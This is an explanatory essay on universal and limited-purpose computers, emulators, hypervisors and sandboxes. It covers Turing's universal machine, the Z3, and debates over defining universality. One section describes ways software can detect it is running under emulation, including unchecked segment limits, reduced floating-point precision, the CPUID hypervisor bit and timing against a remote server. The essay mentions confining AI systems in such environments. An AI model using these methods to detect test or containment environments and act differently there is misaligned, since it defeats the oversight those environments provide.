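# Universal and limited-purpose computers, and whether a program can tell what it is running on

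## What it means to run one machine as a program on another

A universal computer is a machine that, given a description of any other computing machine and that machine's input, produces the same output the other machine would. A limited-purpose computer can perform only a narrower range of computations, fixed by its construction. Alan Turing described the first universal machine, on paper, in 1936, and the processors in phones, laptops and servers are all universal apart from their finite memory. Because a universal computer can run a machine that exists only as a description, the processor a program runs on may itself be a program running on another processor, which may also be a program. Whether software can detect if its processor is physical or simulated is a long-standing question in computer security. It matters to anyone who uses a simulated computer to confine or test software, such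 as a suspected virus or an AI system.

### A state and a rule

A digital computer's state is everything it is storing at a given moment. The computer has a rule that turns its current state and any new input into the next state. In a four-function pocket calculator, the state is little more than the number on the display, an earlier number, and the operation chosen to combine them. The rule is built into the circuitry or, in many calculators, set by a program in permanent memory that runs on a tiny processor. The user can't change the rule in either case, so no sequence of key presses will make the calculator play chess.

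A stored-program computer also has a fixed rule in its circuitry, which is to look up the next instruction in memory and carry it out. Lettieri (2018), in *Virtualization*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, works through the Manchester "Baby" of 1948, arguably the earliest such machine. The Baby had 32 memory locations of 32 bits each, one register for arithmetic (the accumulator) and a counter holding the position of the current instruction. At every step it added one to the counter, fetched the word at that position, took three of the bits as an operation and some of the others as a memory address, and carried the operation out. None of its seven operations was addition, so to add *a* and *b*, a programmer had the machine load −*a*, subtract *b*, store the result, and load the negative of what it had stored. The Baby's first program found the largest proper divisor of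 a number, but with different contents in the same 32 locations, the machine would have done something else.

One can therefore read a program as a description of a machine. Source Academy's JavaScript edition of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* gives the example of a short program that describes a machine for computing factorials and nothing else. An interpreter is a program that reads other programs and carries out their instructions, so when given the factorial program, it behaves as the factorial machine. The textbook points out that an interpreter is a rather simple program, whereas an electrical circuit that accepted the plans of any other circuit as a signal and then behaved like that circuit would be almost unimaginably complex.

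### An old game in a browser tab

*Lemmings* is a puzzle game from the early 1990s for the IBM PC. It consists of instructions for the x86 family of processors, plus requests to DOS, the operating system of the time. Ribbonfarm's *Glitches, uh, find a way*, an essay on computers that imitate computers, describes the layers that run the game in a present-day web browser. The game runs on DOSBox, a program that imitates both DOS and the old PC. DOSBox runs as JavaScript in the browser. The browser's compiler turns the JavaScript into instructions for the computer's processor, which carries out many of them using microcode, a layer of control code inside the chip.

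In each pair of neighbouring layers, the host is the machine or program that runs another machine's instructions, and the guest is the software being run. The terms are relative, so DOSBox is both the host of *Lemmings* and a guest of the browser. Stacks can have more layers than this. JSLinux's *Technical Notes* describe an imitation PC that runs Linux in a browser tab, and in an early release that Linux ran a second imitation PC, which ran Windows NT.

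DOSBox is an emulator, a program that carries out another machine's instructions in software. Lettieri (2018) explains in *Emulation* that an emulator is built around a loop that fetches one guest instruction, decodes it, executes it and starts again. Everything the guest does passes through this loop. The guest's registers and memory are variables in the emulator, and its devices are functions. When the guest reads from the keyboard, the emulator calls a function that returns a byte, and the emulator's author decides where that byte comes from. A hard disk can be an ordinary file on the host. When the guest writes to sector 10 of its disk, the emulator changes 512 bytes of the file, starting at byte 5,120.

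The loop is slow, and emulators have a faster method. DOSBox Staging's *CPU*, a manual page for a current offshoot of DOSBox, describes both. The emulator's "normal" core interprets the game instruction by instruction. Its "dynamic" core translates blocks of the game into host instructions and runs those, which puts three to five times less load on the host processor but makes timing less accurate.

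A hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, lets most guest instructions run directly on the physical processor. As *Hardware Assisted Virtualization* (Lettieri, 2018) explains, the hypervisor loads the guest's registers into the processor and lets the guest run until it reaches an instruction that it must not execute directly, such as one that addresses a device. The processor then returns control to the hypervisor, which imitates that instruction in software and resumes the guest. This works only where host and guest share the same basic architecture. A hypervisor on an x86 laptop could run the arithmetic in *Lemmings* at full speed and step in when the game reads the keyboard, but a phone with a different kind of processor needs an emulator to run the game. In both cases, the machine that the guest appears to have is called a virtual machine, and physical hardware with no emulator or hypervisor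 in between is called bare metal.

A sandbox confines a program's effects and need not imitate anything, although the same software often does both. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines a sandbox as a tightly controlled environment for an untrusted application, usually without access to the file system or the network. The browser tab that runs DOSBox is a sandbox. According to js-dos' *DOSBox ported to Emscripten*, the project page for the browser version, games save their files to a file system that by default exists only in memory, so saved games vanish when the player closes the page.

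### Real for whom?

Lettieri's slides on virtualization define a virtual thing as one that behaves like some real thing *with respect to some observer*. A claim that an imitation is good is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the observer.

The slides make this exact. Let the real machine have a set of states and a function *T-next* that takes each state to the following one, and let the virtual machine have its own states and its own function *V-next*. Add a map, *interp*, which assigns to each virtual state the real state it stands for. The imitation is correct if, for every virtual state *v*,

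*interp*(*V-next*(*v*)) = *T-next*(*interp*(*v*)).

Taking a step in the virtual machine and then translating its state into a real-machine state gives the same result as translating first and then taking a step in the real machine. So if the two machines start in matching states, they match after one step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step. An observer who looks only at real-machine states, whether on the real machine or translated from the virtual one, will never find a difference.

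The agreement matters because somebody has to choose what counts as part of the state. For his emulated Baby, Lettieri chose the memory, the accumulator and the counter. He left out the individual vacuum tubes, the original's handling of each word one bit at a time, and the time a program takes to run. In 1948 the Baby took 52 minutes to run the divisor program; the emulator runs a slightly amended version in 0.023 seconds. Comparing the final contents of memory would not distinguish the two machines, but timing them would, because the emulator is more than a hundred thousand times faster.

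The observer can also be software, in which case "observing" needs a meaning that does not depend on minds. Lettieri's definition is that a program observes something if its behaviour, for example what it prints, changes depending on that thing. Saying that a program can tell emulated hardware from real hardware then means that someone could write it so that its output differs between the two. The Ribbonfarm essay's remark that *Lemmings* doesn't "know" its DOS is an imitation can be taken literally if "know" means only "observe" in this sense.

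DOSBox Staging emulates a generic x86 processor of adjustable speed rather than a particular chip. For nearly every DOS game this is as good as a 386, because games written over almost two decades of Intel processors mostly depend on the shared instruction set and a suitable speed. A few games, including *Contra* and *FIFA International Soccer*, rewrite their own code as they run or use tricks against debuggers. For these, the emulator also has to imitate the prefetch queue, a small buffer of instructions that the chip has fetched ahead of time. If a program overwrites an instruction that is already in the queue, a real chip of that era may still execute the old version, while an emulator without a queue executes the new one.

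### The processor and the surroundings

When the subject is a running program, "Is this real?" can mean at least two things, and people often confuse them. One is whether the processor is real, meaning whether physical hardware or a host program carries out the instructions. The other is whether the program's surroundings are real, including the files, the network and the people it communicates with.

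Whether a program's processor is emulated doesn't determine whether its data and network are real. JSLinux has an emulated processor, but it also has internet access, capped at 40 kilobytes a second. A request sent from inside the browser tab reaches a real web server, whose owner may care about it. This combination is common. *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Hoffman, 2011) gives cloud computing as a standard use of virtual hardware, and a program that finds a hypervisor beneath it would be badly mistaken to conclude that the customer records on its disk are fake. The opposite combination is just as easy to arrange. If someone fills a physical PC's disk with invented documents and connects it to a network of dummy servers, every test of the processor will still correctly indicate bare metal.

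A program's surroundings may also be partly real and partly simulated. In the browser version of *Lemmings*, the disk is temporary and the sound card doesn't exist, but a real person is pressing the keys. Evidence about whether one part is real is therefore only weak evidence about the others.

### Judging from inside and from outside

Whether an emulated machine can be distinguished from the original also depends on who is judging. A program running on the machine has its instructions and inputs to go on, while a person outside can time it with a wristwatch, look at the window the game is running in, and open the case.

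In *A Linux system running over JavaScript*, a thread of reader comments about JSLinux, PhracturedBlue (2011) reported a speed of about 20 BogoMips, a rough figure that Linux calculates at startup by counting passes through a loop against clock ticks. Another reader got the same figure, noted that it fitted a PC from 1994, and ran a simple loop that took 400 times as long as on his own computer. A third found it strange that two different browsers gave exactly 20.21. A fourth gave the likely explanation. If nothing ties the emulated clock to the time of day, the figure is just emulated instructions per emulated tick, so it stays the same however fast the host is, and from inside the machine looks like an ordinary old PC.

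Measuring the true speed requires a clock outside the emulator. js-dos' *Performance testing* (2025) describes how the developers adapted a standard benchmark that originally timed itself with the system clock, which is not very accurate in DOSBox. The modified benchmark prints a marker whenever it would have read the clock. The web page containing the emulator intercepts the marker and does the timing with the browser's clock.

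Some old games wait by counting through a loop, and the wait is too short when an emulated processor runs too fast. The Internet Archive, which hosts thousands of DOS games in the browser, has a help entry for programs that run "WAY TOO FAST". It tells players to press Ctrl-F11 until the speed is reasonable. The loop makes the same number of passes before and after the change, so only the player can see that anything was wrong.

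### Why a program might never be able to tell

Suppose a program runs twice, once directly on hardware and once under a host. If both runs start from the same state, every instruction has the same result in both, and every input is the same, including clock readings and any random numbers the hardware supplies, then the two runs go through the same states from beginning to end. Any test the program performs on its hardware is part of the run, so even an elaborate test gives the same result both times and cannot detect the host. A virtual machine is called transparent if this holds for every guest. *On the impossibility of detecting Virtual Machine monitors* (Gueron and Seifert, 2009) is one formal treatment of the question.

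The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Every input to the guest passes through the host.
2. The host answers every instruction and request as the real machine would.
3. The guest has no clock that the host does not control.

An emulator comes close to satisfying the assumption about inputs automatically, since the guest receives only what the emulator's code supplies. Under a hypervisor, the guest runs on the actual chip. To satisfy the same assumption, the designer must check, for each instruction, whether running it directly would leave the guest in the state the real machine would have reached and the rest of the host undisturbed.

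Correct answers are harder to guarantee. One of JSLinux's listed limitations is that it does not check segment limits, the boundaries that an x86 processor can place around a region of memory. A program could deliberately overstep such a boundary and check for the error that a real chip would raise. DOSBox in the browser calculates with less than the 80-bit precision of the original floating-point hardware, so a program could detect the difference in the last digits of a well-chosen sum. A program may be able to detect an emulator even when no single answer is wrong. According to Lettieri's notes on emulation, an emulated printer may report that it is ready every time, because a very fast real printer might do so. But a program that checks ten thousand times and never finds the printer busy has some reason to suspect emulation.

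Some hosts are deliberately made detectable. Microsoft's *Is this real?* states the ideal that a virtual environment should be indistinguishable from a native one, then gives the documented way to detect Microsoft's own hypervisor. A program executes the processor's identification instruction, CPUID, and checks bit 31 of one of the registers it fills. A vendor may want different licence terms for virtual machines, or a warning when a driver is known to fail on them. The bit can mislead, because on a server with the hypervisor switched on, it is set even in the administrator's main copy of Windows, which most people would think of as the host.

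A guest might still detect emulation from the clock, because emulation slows a program down. According to the rough table in DOSBoxWiki's *Performance*, a 4 GHz Core i5 can emulate a Pentium III of about 500 MHz. A host can hide the slowdown by giving the guest a virtual clock that it slows or stops while it does its own work. If the host supplies everything the guest receives, including the time, the guest has nothing to compare that clock with. With an internet connection, however, a guest in JSLinux could ask a remote server for the time, count off some millions of its own instructions, ask again, and work out how fast its processor really runs. The host could rewrite the server's replies, but it would then have to keep every other dated thing that arrives over the network consistent with them.

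## Turing's universal machine and the first computers, 1936–1950

A guest in a closed setting can't detect a host that reproduces every one of its steps. Alan Turing was the first to show that a single host could do this for every possible guest, in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He was working on a different problem, posed by the mathematician David Hilbert, who had asked for a mechanical method of deciding whether any statement of first-order logic can be proved. Turing wanted to show that there is no such method, so he needed an exact definition of "mechanical".

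### A machine as a table of rules

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right or stay put, and which state to enter next.

Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The person uses a limited number of different symbols, has a limited number of "states of mind", and can take in only a few symbols at a glance. For example, nobody can tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number without comparing them figure by figure. Turing argued that any calculation by fixed rules breaks down into small steps like these, each of which a machine can do.

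He admitted that such an argument has to appeal to intuition, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, nobody has found a counterexample, and independent definitions of computability cover exactly the same functions. When people say that a universal computer can run "any other machine", they usually mean any machine that such a table can describe.

### Writing the table as a string

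Here is a machine with two rules:

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | 1 | right | 1 |

The machine starts in state 1 on a blank tape and writes 010101… forever. It is a slightly shorter version of the first example in Turing's paper, which leaves an empty square after each digit.

To put a table on a tape, Turing wrote each state as a D followed by as many As as the state's number, so state 2 is DAA. He wrote symbols as a D followed by Cs: a blank is D, 0 is DC and 1 is DCC. The letters L, R and N stand for moving left, moving right and not moving. With a semicolon in front of each rule, the whole machine becomes

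`;DADDCRDAA;DAADDCCRDA`

The first rule reads DA (in state 1), D (scanning a blank), DC (write 0), R (move right), DAA (go to state 2). Turing also gave each letter a digit, so this machine can be written as the number 731332531173113322531. Every Turing machine has such a number, which another machine can read as input.

### Two steps of the universal machine

The universal machine is a Turing machine with its own fixed table. Its tape starts with the guest's rules, then a double colon, then a record of the guest's current situation. The record lists the symbols on the guest's tape from left to right and puts the guest's state just before the scanned symbol. The two-rule machine starts in state 1 on a blank square, so its first record is DAD:

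`;DADDCRDAA;DAADDCCRDA::DAD`

The universal machine then repeats this cycle:

1. Find the latest record and pick out the state and the scanned symbol.
2. Compare them with the beginning of each rule, starting from the rightmost rule, until one matches.
3. If the matching rule writes a 0 or 1 on a blank square, print that digit as output.
4. Write a new record, which is a copy of the old one with the changes that the rule specifies.

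In the first step, the state and symbol are DAD. The rightmost rule begins with DAAD, which doesn't match. The other rule begins with DAD, which does. The rest of that rule is DC, R, DAA, so the universal machine prints 0 and writes a record with a 0 on the tape and the guest in state 2, scanning the next blank:

`::DAD:0:DCDAAD`

In the second step, the state and symbol are DAAD, and the rightmost rule matches immediately. It continues DCC, R, DA. The universal machine prints 1 and writes a record with 0 and 1 on the tape and the guest back in state 1:

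`::DAD:0:DCDAAD:1:DCDCCDAD`

The digits between the colons, 0 and 1 so far, are what the guest would have written by itself. (Turing's original table leaves out the last D when the guest moves onto a fresh square. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the logician Emil Post fixed this in 1947.)

### Why one table is enough

The universal machine has a fixed number of states, while its guest might have a million. It can still simulate the guest because it compares strings one letter at a time, which doesn't require a separate state for each of the guest's states.

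*On computable numbers* reserves every second square of the tape for temporary marks. To check a rule, the universal machine marks the letters of the current state and symbol with *y*, and the opening letters of the rule with *x*. It finds the first letter marked *x* and the first marked *y*. If they are the same, it erases both marks and goes on to the next pair. It never has to hold more than one letter at a time. State 1,000,000 is written as a D followed by a million As, so comparing it takes a very long time, but the procedure is the same as for state 2. Copying works the same way, and simulating a machine with hundreds of symbols only requires longer strings of Cs.

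A universal machine can run a copy of itself, as course notes from the University of Toronto point out. It has a finite table like any other machine, so someone can write that table on the tape, followed by the table of a third machine for the copy to run. The construction doesn't limit the number of layers.

None of these guests can detect its host, because a Turing machine has no clock or outside input that could reveal the host. Turing set aside what he called choice machines, which stop at certain points and wait for an outside operator to make a choice. A host can run those too, but somebody has to supply the choices, and those choices might give the guest information about its host.

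Turing used the universal machine to prove that some problems have no mechanical solution. Suppose a machine, the "decider", could read any machine's description and decide whether that machine goes on printing digits forever. The decider and the universal machine could then be combined into a new machine, H. H goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, treating each as a possible description and skipping those the decider rejects. When it reaches the *n*th number that passes, it runs the machine described until it has that machine's *n*th digit, then prints that digit. Each stage finishes, so H prints forever and the decider must accept H's own number. But when H reaches its own number, it has to work out the digit it is about to print by running a copy of itself up to the same point, where the copy has to do the same, so H never gets the digit. This contradicts the conclusion that every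 stage finishes, so no decider exists.

By a similar argument, no machine can determine for every description whether the machine described will ever print a 0. A host can run any guest, but no general method can predict what a guest will do. This is one reason to run a suspicious program in an emulator and watch it.

### The machines people built

The machines available in 1936, such as desk calculators, could do only a narrow range of calculations. In the 1830s, the mathematician Charles Babbage had planned a more ambitious machine, the Analytical Engine, which would store numbers on wheels and take its instructions from punched cards. The design also let a result determine which cards the machine would use next. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, credited Babbage with "all the essential ideas" of a digital computer. Turing estimated that the Engine would have been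 faster than a human calculator but about 100 times slower than the computer at Manchester, which was slow by the standards of 1950. Babbage never completed the Engine, but Turing used its entirely mechanical design as evidence that electricity has no theoretical importance in computing.

Electronics made computers faster. Many early machines used relays, which are switches moved by an electromagnet and a spring. *The Stored-Program Universal Computer* explains that in a vacuum tube, only a beam of electrons moves. Colossus, which British codebreakers used from 1944 against a German teleprinter cipher, was built from vacuum tubes. It read an intercepted message from a loop of paper tape, combined it with patterns that the operators had set up, and counted how often a chosen condition held. The operators could change the condition with switches and plugs, which made Colossus flexible. But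 it was still a limited-purpose machine, because it had no program in memory and hardly any memory for intermediate results.

The ENIAC, completed at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945, was much closer to universal. It did general arithmetic electronically and could branch depending on the sign of a result. Programmers set up each problem by running cables between its units and turning switches, which could take days. Its writable memory held only about twenty ten-digit numbers, which left very little room for the state of a machine it was simulating.

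In 1948, ENIAC's programmers rewired it to read coded instructions from banks of switches, which had previously held tables of constants, and carry them out one by one. After that, they could change programs by setting switches instead of rewiring the machine. The fixed wiring was in effect an interpreter for whatever program was set on the switches. The change made ENIAC slower, because its units had been able to work at the same time and now mostly worked one at a time. A program also couldn't change its own instructions, because the machine couldn't turn the switches.

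By then, several groups were planning computers that kept instructions and data in the same electronic memory. According to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, the mathematician John von Neumann had learned of the universal machine before the war, when he and Turing were at Princeton, and in 1945 he set out a design of this kind, the EDVAC. The Manchester "Baby" of 1948 was arguably the first working example. Turing called computers of this kind practical versions of his universal machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against concluding that Turing invented the modern computer, since many people in science, engineering and industry contributed to it.

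Storing programs in the same memory as data makes a computer much easier to use, but universality doesn't require it. Turing's universal machine can't change its own table of instructions, because only the table of the machine it simulates is on the tape. A universal computer does need enough writable memory and some way for a result to affect what happens next.

### Was the Z3 universal?

Konrad Zuse's Z3, built in Berlin between 1938 and 1941, seems to fail the second requirement. It read arithmetic instructions from a punched tape and carried them out in order. It had no conditional branch, an instruction that sends the machine to a different part of the program if some condition holds. Gluing the ends of the tape together would make the program repeat, but the machine would do the same operations on every pass.

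Rojas (1997), in *How to Make Zuse's Z3 a Universal Computer*, showed that this is enough to simulate any Turing machine whose tape has a fixed, finite length. The program carries out every branch each time, but only one has any effect.

Suppose a program has several numbered sections and a variable *z* contains the number of the one that should count. At the start of each section, the program calculates a value *t* that is 0 if this is the chosen section and 1 otherwise. Wherever the original program would set a variable *a* to some new value, the modified program sets it to

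*a* × *t* + (new value) × (1 − *t*).

If *t* is 1, *a* keeps its old value. If *t* is 0, *a* takes the new one.

The program also has to calculate *t* without a branch. For section *j*, it computes *d* = (*z* − *j*)² and divides *d* by *d* − 0.001. If *z* = *j*, the result is 0. Otherwise it is slightly more than 1. In section 2 with *z* = 3, for example, *d* is 1 and the result is about 1.001. The program then adds 65,536 and subtracts it. The Z3 kept only 16 binary places after the point, so the small fraction is lost in the addition and the subtraction leaves exactly 1.

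To look things up in tables, a Turing machine simulator also has to read from memory addresses that it has just calculated. The Z3 had no instruction for that either. Rojas's program reads every address in the table and uses the same trick to keep only the right value. This takes about ten arithmetic operations per address, so a lookup in a table of 50 entries needs about 500. Zuse had designed the machine to halt and light a lamp on any undefined operation, such as 0/0. To stop the loop, the program divides 0 by the number of the simulated machine's current state, which is 0 for the halting state.

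The proof is correct, but it shows little about what the Z3 could usefully do. Rojas wrote that "nobody would program the Z3 in this way". The machine throws away nearly all of its work, and Rojas acknowledges in the abstract of the published version, *How to make Zuse's Z3 a universal computer* (1998), that the program on the punched tape grows enormously. The program must list each memory address separately, so adding memory means lengthening the program. One could object that this amounts to building a bigger processor. Rojas replied that ordinary computers also need changes to the processor once their memory outgrows the addresses it can handle.

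He also explained why the result is less strange than it looks. Multiplication and division consist of many small steps, and the Z3's circuits determine at each step what to do next. The machine's arithmetic therefore already contained conditional branches, and the program lets the programmer use them. So the Z3 was universal in principle, apart from its finite memory, but in practice it was a calculator. Later definitions differ on how much help a machine may get from its program and its encoding and still count as universal.

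### What Turing claimed in 1950

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* is famous for the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and must work out which is which. Turing included a short section on universality to explain why only digital computers need to take part.

Turing first defined a discrete state machine, which jumps from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that turns a third of a circle every second unless a lever holds it. A lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. A small table gives the next position for each current position and lever setting. A digital computer that has this table can work out what the wheel will do, and so can mimic it. Turing called digital computers universal because they can mimic any discrete state machine in this way.

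Turing wrote that a computer can mimic another machine only if it has enough storage, is fast enough, and is programmed afresh for each machine it is to mimic. It could then play the imitation game against that machine, and the interrogator "would be unable to distinguish them". Speed matters because the interrogator is outside the computer and can time its replies.

Turing measured a machine's storage as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can be in, which we would now call its number of bits. The three-state wheel has about 1.6 bits, and the Manchester machine had about 165,000, or roughly 20 kilobytes. A host needs at least as much storage as the part of the guest's storage that is in use, plus room for the emulator. The Manchester machine therefore couldn't have run a full copy of itself without extra storage.

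The claim also has a limit. Turing wrote of discrete state machines that "strictly speaking there are no such machines", because everything really moves continuously. A light switch, for example, passes through positions between on and off, which people ignore because they rarely matter. A universal computer can mimic whatever is in a machine's table, but the table includes the warmth of a chip, the exact moment at which a signal arrives and the effects of a failing component only if someone has put them there.

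### Why no real computer is strictly universal

"Nobody has ever built a universal computer", Rojas wrote, because a universal computer needs unlimited memory. Finite memory rules out even some simple tasks. The second example in Turing's 1936 paper is a machine that prints 001011011101111…, with each run of 1s longer than the last. A computer with *N* bits of storage has at most 2^*N* states. Without input, its next state depends only on its present one, so once a state recurs, everything after it repeats too, and the output must eventually cycle or stop. Turing's sequence never settles into a cycle, so no finite computer can print it correctly forever.

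In practice nobody would see the failure. The Manchester machine had about 10^50,000 possible states, and a program that used a decent part of its memory to count the 1s would not go wrong until long after the machine had worn out. Any calculation that finishes uses only a finite amount of tape. People therefore call a computer universal if its processor could do everything a Turing machine does, given enough memory, which a pocket calculator's could not. Turing pointed out in 1950 that one can imagine adding more storage whenever a calculation needs it.

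Finite memory matters for emulation. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory can't fit both an emulator and the contents of another laptop's full 8 gigabytes in memory. It can keep some of the emulated laptop's memory on disk, and the emulated laptop will still produce the right answers, but more slowly.

### What simulation costs

Turing's universal machine is extremely slow. It writes a complete new record for every step of the guest and never erases the old ones. It travels the length of the tape to copy a single letter, and the tape keeps getting longer. For a guest that writes on a fresh square at each step, like the two-rule machine above, the number of moves grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of steps simulated.

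Much faster methods exist. By 1966, it was known that a machine with one tape can simulate *t* steps of a guest with several tapes, each with its own head, in about *t*² steps, and that some tasks require that many on one tape. That year, Hennie and Stearns proved in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* that a machine with two tapes can do this in about *t* log *t* steps. For a million steps, *t*² is a trillion, while *t* log *t* (with logarithms to base 2) is about 20 million. Both figures leave out a constant factor that depends on the guest.

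The guest's heads can move in different directions, but the host has to read all the scanned symbols together. The host stores the guest's tapes as parallel tracks on one of its own tapes and keeps the scanned symbols lined up in a "home" column. When a guest head moves, the host slides that head's track instead. Sliding the whole track each time would bring the running time back to *t*².

Hennie and Stearns divided the tape on either side of the home column into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, with spare room in each. Most moves disturb only the smallest areas. When those are full or empty, the host moves symbols to or from the next area out, which leaves enough slack that it won't need to go that far again for a while. An area twice as big takes about twice as much work to rearrange, but the host rearranges it only about half as often. Each size therefore takes about the same total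 work, proportional to *t*, and the host uses about log *t* sizes.

Hennie and Stearns design a separate two-tape host for each guest. Later versions of the proof use a single universal machine with a few extra tapes, and the *t* log *t* bound still holds.

The theorem has limited bearing on real emulators. The logarithm comes from having to move symbols along a tape, whereas an ordinary computer can go straight to any memory address. If an emulator needs, say, 30 host instructions for a typical guest instruction, it needs about 30 times as many for the whole run, however long that is. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on running time, so it doesn't prove that a guest must run slower than the original machine. The emulated Baby, for example, is far faster than the original. The theorem also leaves out constant factors, which a guest with access to an outside clock could measure.

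## Which programs are universal, and what universality costs, 1953–2021

Turing described one universal machine but gave no general test for whether another machine is universal. In the 1950s, John McCarthy and Claude Shannon asked for a definition that would cover all universal machines. According to *In Memory of Martin Davis* (Calvert, Harizanov and colleagues, 2024), McCarthy and Shannon wanted the definition to address how simple the encoding has to be, meaning the way a guest is written down for its host. A good definition would also settle when a program, such as a text editor or a game, counts as a machine for other programs.

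### When the encoder does the work

To run a machine *T* with input *x* on a host *U*, someone has to write *T* and *x* in a form that *U* accepts, and afterwards read the answer off *U*'s output. By the usual test, *U* is universal if one fixed way of encoding and one fixed way of decoding work for every *T* and *x*:

*decode*(*U*(*encode*(*T*, *x*))) = *T*(*x*).

*Small Universal Petri Nets with Inhibitor Arcs* (2013) adds the condition that the encoding and decoding must not be too complicated. Without this condition, as *Free agency and determinism* (2021) points out, a machine that does nothing would count as universal. The equation holds even if *U* just copies its input to its output, as long as the decoder is a program that reads the description of *T* and runs it.

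One remedy is to allow only mechanical substitution. *Some Considerations on Universality* (2009) gives the example of writing the symbols 0, 1, a and c as 00, 01, 10 and 11, which a device with a small fixed memory can do in a single pass. Turing's strings of As and Cs are an encoding of this kind.

A strict limit on what the encoder may compute when it prepares a machine's input excludes machines that many people want to call universal. A two-counter machine stores just two whole numbers and can add 1, subtract 1 and test for 0. Marvin Minsky proved that it can carry out any computation if the encoder supplies the input *n* as an exponential such as 2^*n*. The machine can't compute that exponential itself, so it counts as universal only if the encoder is allowed to do so.

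### Davis's test

Martin Davis found a way around the problem in 1956. His test ignores the host's output and looks only at whether the host halts.

Some starting positions of a machine *M* lead to a halt and others don't. A second machine can list the ones that do, by running *M* from all of them in parallel, adding one more starting position in each round, and printing each position when its run halts. A set that some machine can list in this way is called computably enumerable. Davis called *M* universal if its set of halting positions is complete, which means that for every computably enumerable set *W* there is a computable function σ such that

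*x* is in *W* exactly when σ(*x*) is a halting position of *M*.

The function σ is an encoder, and Davis allowed it to be arbitrarily complex, provided that it always finishes. This restriction is enough, because no program that always finishes can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

A shorter version of Turing's argument about the decider shows why. Suppose there were such a program, *Halts*. Someone could then write a program, *Contrary*, that takes the text of any program *p* and uses *Halts* to find out whether *p* halts when given its own text. *Contrary* loops forever if *p* would halt, and halts if *p* wouldn't. Given its own text, *Contrary* therefore halts if and only if it doesn't halt. This is a contradiction, so *Halts* can't exist.

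An encoder therefore can't work out whether the guest halts and pass the answer to *M*. If a simple procedure could determine which of *M*'s starting positions lead to a halt, then σ followed by that procedure would decide halting for every program. So *M* itself must do the unbounded part of the computation. Davis proved that any machine that passes his test can simulate all Turing machines.

A machine can have an undecidable halting problem without being universal. Pratt (2007) noted in *Definition of universal Turing machine* that Friedberg and Muchnik had proved in the 1950s that some computably enumerable sets are undecidable, but that being able to decide them would not be enough to decide the general halting problem. In the same discussion, Davis (2007) described it as a "bad 'custom'" to call a machine universal only because its halting problem is undecidable.

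### The dispute over Wolfram's smallest machine

In 2007, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram offered $25,000 to anyone who could settle whether a certain Turing machine with two states, three symbols and six rules is universal. Alex Smith, a student in Birmingham, won the prize that October by proving that it is.

Smith's guest was a cyclic tag system, which consists of a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of other strings. At each step, the system deletes the first digit of its string and, if that digit was a 1, adds the current list item to the end of the string. It then moves to the next item, returning to the first after the last. Cyclic tag systems can simulate any Turing machine.

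Smith showed that Wolfram's machine can run a cyclic tag system for any fixed number of steps if someone prepares its tape for that number. He then put preparations for longer and longer runs one after another on an infinite tape. He described the rule for producing them in *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* (Smith 2007). It starts with one cycle of the list and doubles the number of cycles each time. The rule is clearly not universal, so he concluded that Wolfram's machine must be.

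Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected in the same mailing-list thread that this reasoning would make a linear bounded automaton universal. A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine that can use only as much tape as its input takes up. It has a finite number of possible configurations on any input, so one can always determine whether it halts.

Suppose a helper repeatedly gives the automaton the same problem, adding one square of tape each time. If a universal machine would halt on the problem, the automaton will too, once the tape is long enough. The combination is universal, even though the automaton isn't and the helper only adds squares. A weak encoder like this helper therefore doesn't prove that the machine it serves is universal.

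Smith first replied that the helper would need to know in advance how long a search would take. Pratt answered that the helper only has to keep adding squares. Smith later acknowledged a mistake in one of his messages, though not in the proof, and wrote that definitions based on halting seemed more likely to avoid the problem.

Todd Rowland of Wolfram Research defended Smith's infinite, non-repeating tape. He called it controversial but a natural extension of the infinite tapes with a repeating pattern that researchers had allowed since the 1960s. He challenged the critics to find a machine that was obviously too simple to be universal but could do a universal computation from a similar tape.

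Rob van Glabbeek produced one the next day. To prepare the tape, he runs a universal machine on every input *i* for every number of steps *t*. If the machine halts on *i* within *t* steps, he writes *i* copies of the letter a, followed by a b. Otherwise he writes filler. His own machine has three states and five symbols. It receives a number *k* as a row of *k* c's and searches the tape for a matching row of a's. It only looks up the answer, but it halts exactly if the universal machine halts on *k*.

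Rowland replied that van Glabbeek had embedded an oracle, a source of ready-made answers, in the tape. Smith pointed out that van Glabbeek's encoder runs a program, whereas his own only rearranges a program's text. This difference makes Smith's encoding much more respectable than van Glabbeek's, but it doesn't answer Pratt, whose helper doesn't run anything either.

The thread didn't produce an agreed definition. In *Smallest universal machine*, Davis (2007), who sat on the prize committee, wrote that as far as he knew no member had passed judgement on the 40-page proof. Later authors usually call Wolfram's machine "weakly" universal. It has no halting state, so applying Davis's test requires choosing some other event to count as halting. Damien Woods named two machines as the smallest known to be universal in the standard sense, in which the tape is blank except for a finite input. One has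 four states and six symbols, and the other has six states and four symbols.

McCarthy (2007) recalled in *Simplest universal Turing machine* that in the 1950s he had thought the smallest universal machine would reveal something about the nature of computation. It didn't, because the proofs and encodings got more elaborate as the machines got simpler.

### Universality by accident

Rule 110 is a row of cells, each black or white, that all change together. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black. A black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black. In 2004, Matthew Cook published a proof that these two rules are enough for universality. Some patterns travel along the row at steady speeds, and Cook arranged them so that their collisions carry out the steps of a cyclic tag system. The row must start with repeating patterns that extend forever in both directions,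 so Rule 110 is also universal only in a weak sense.

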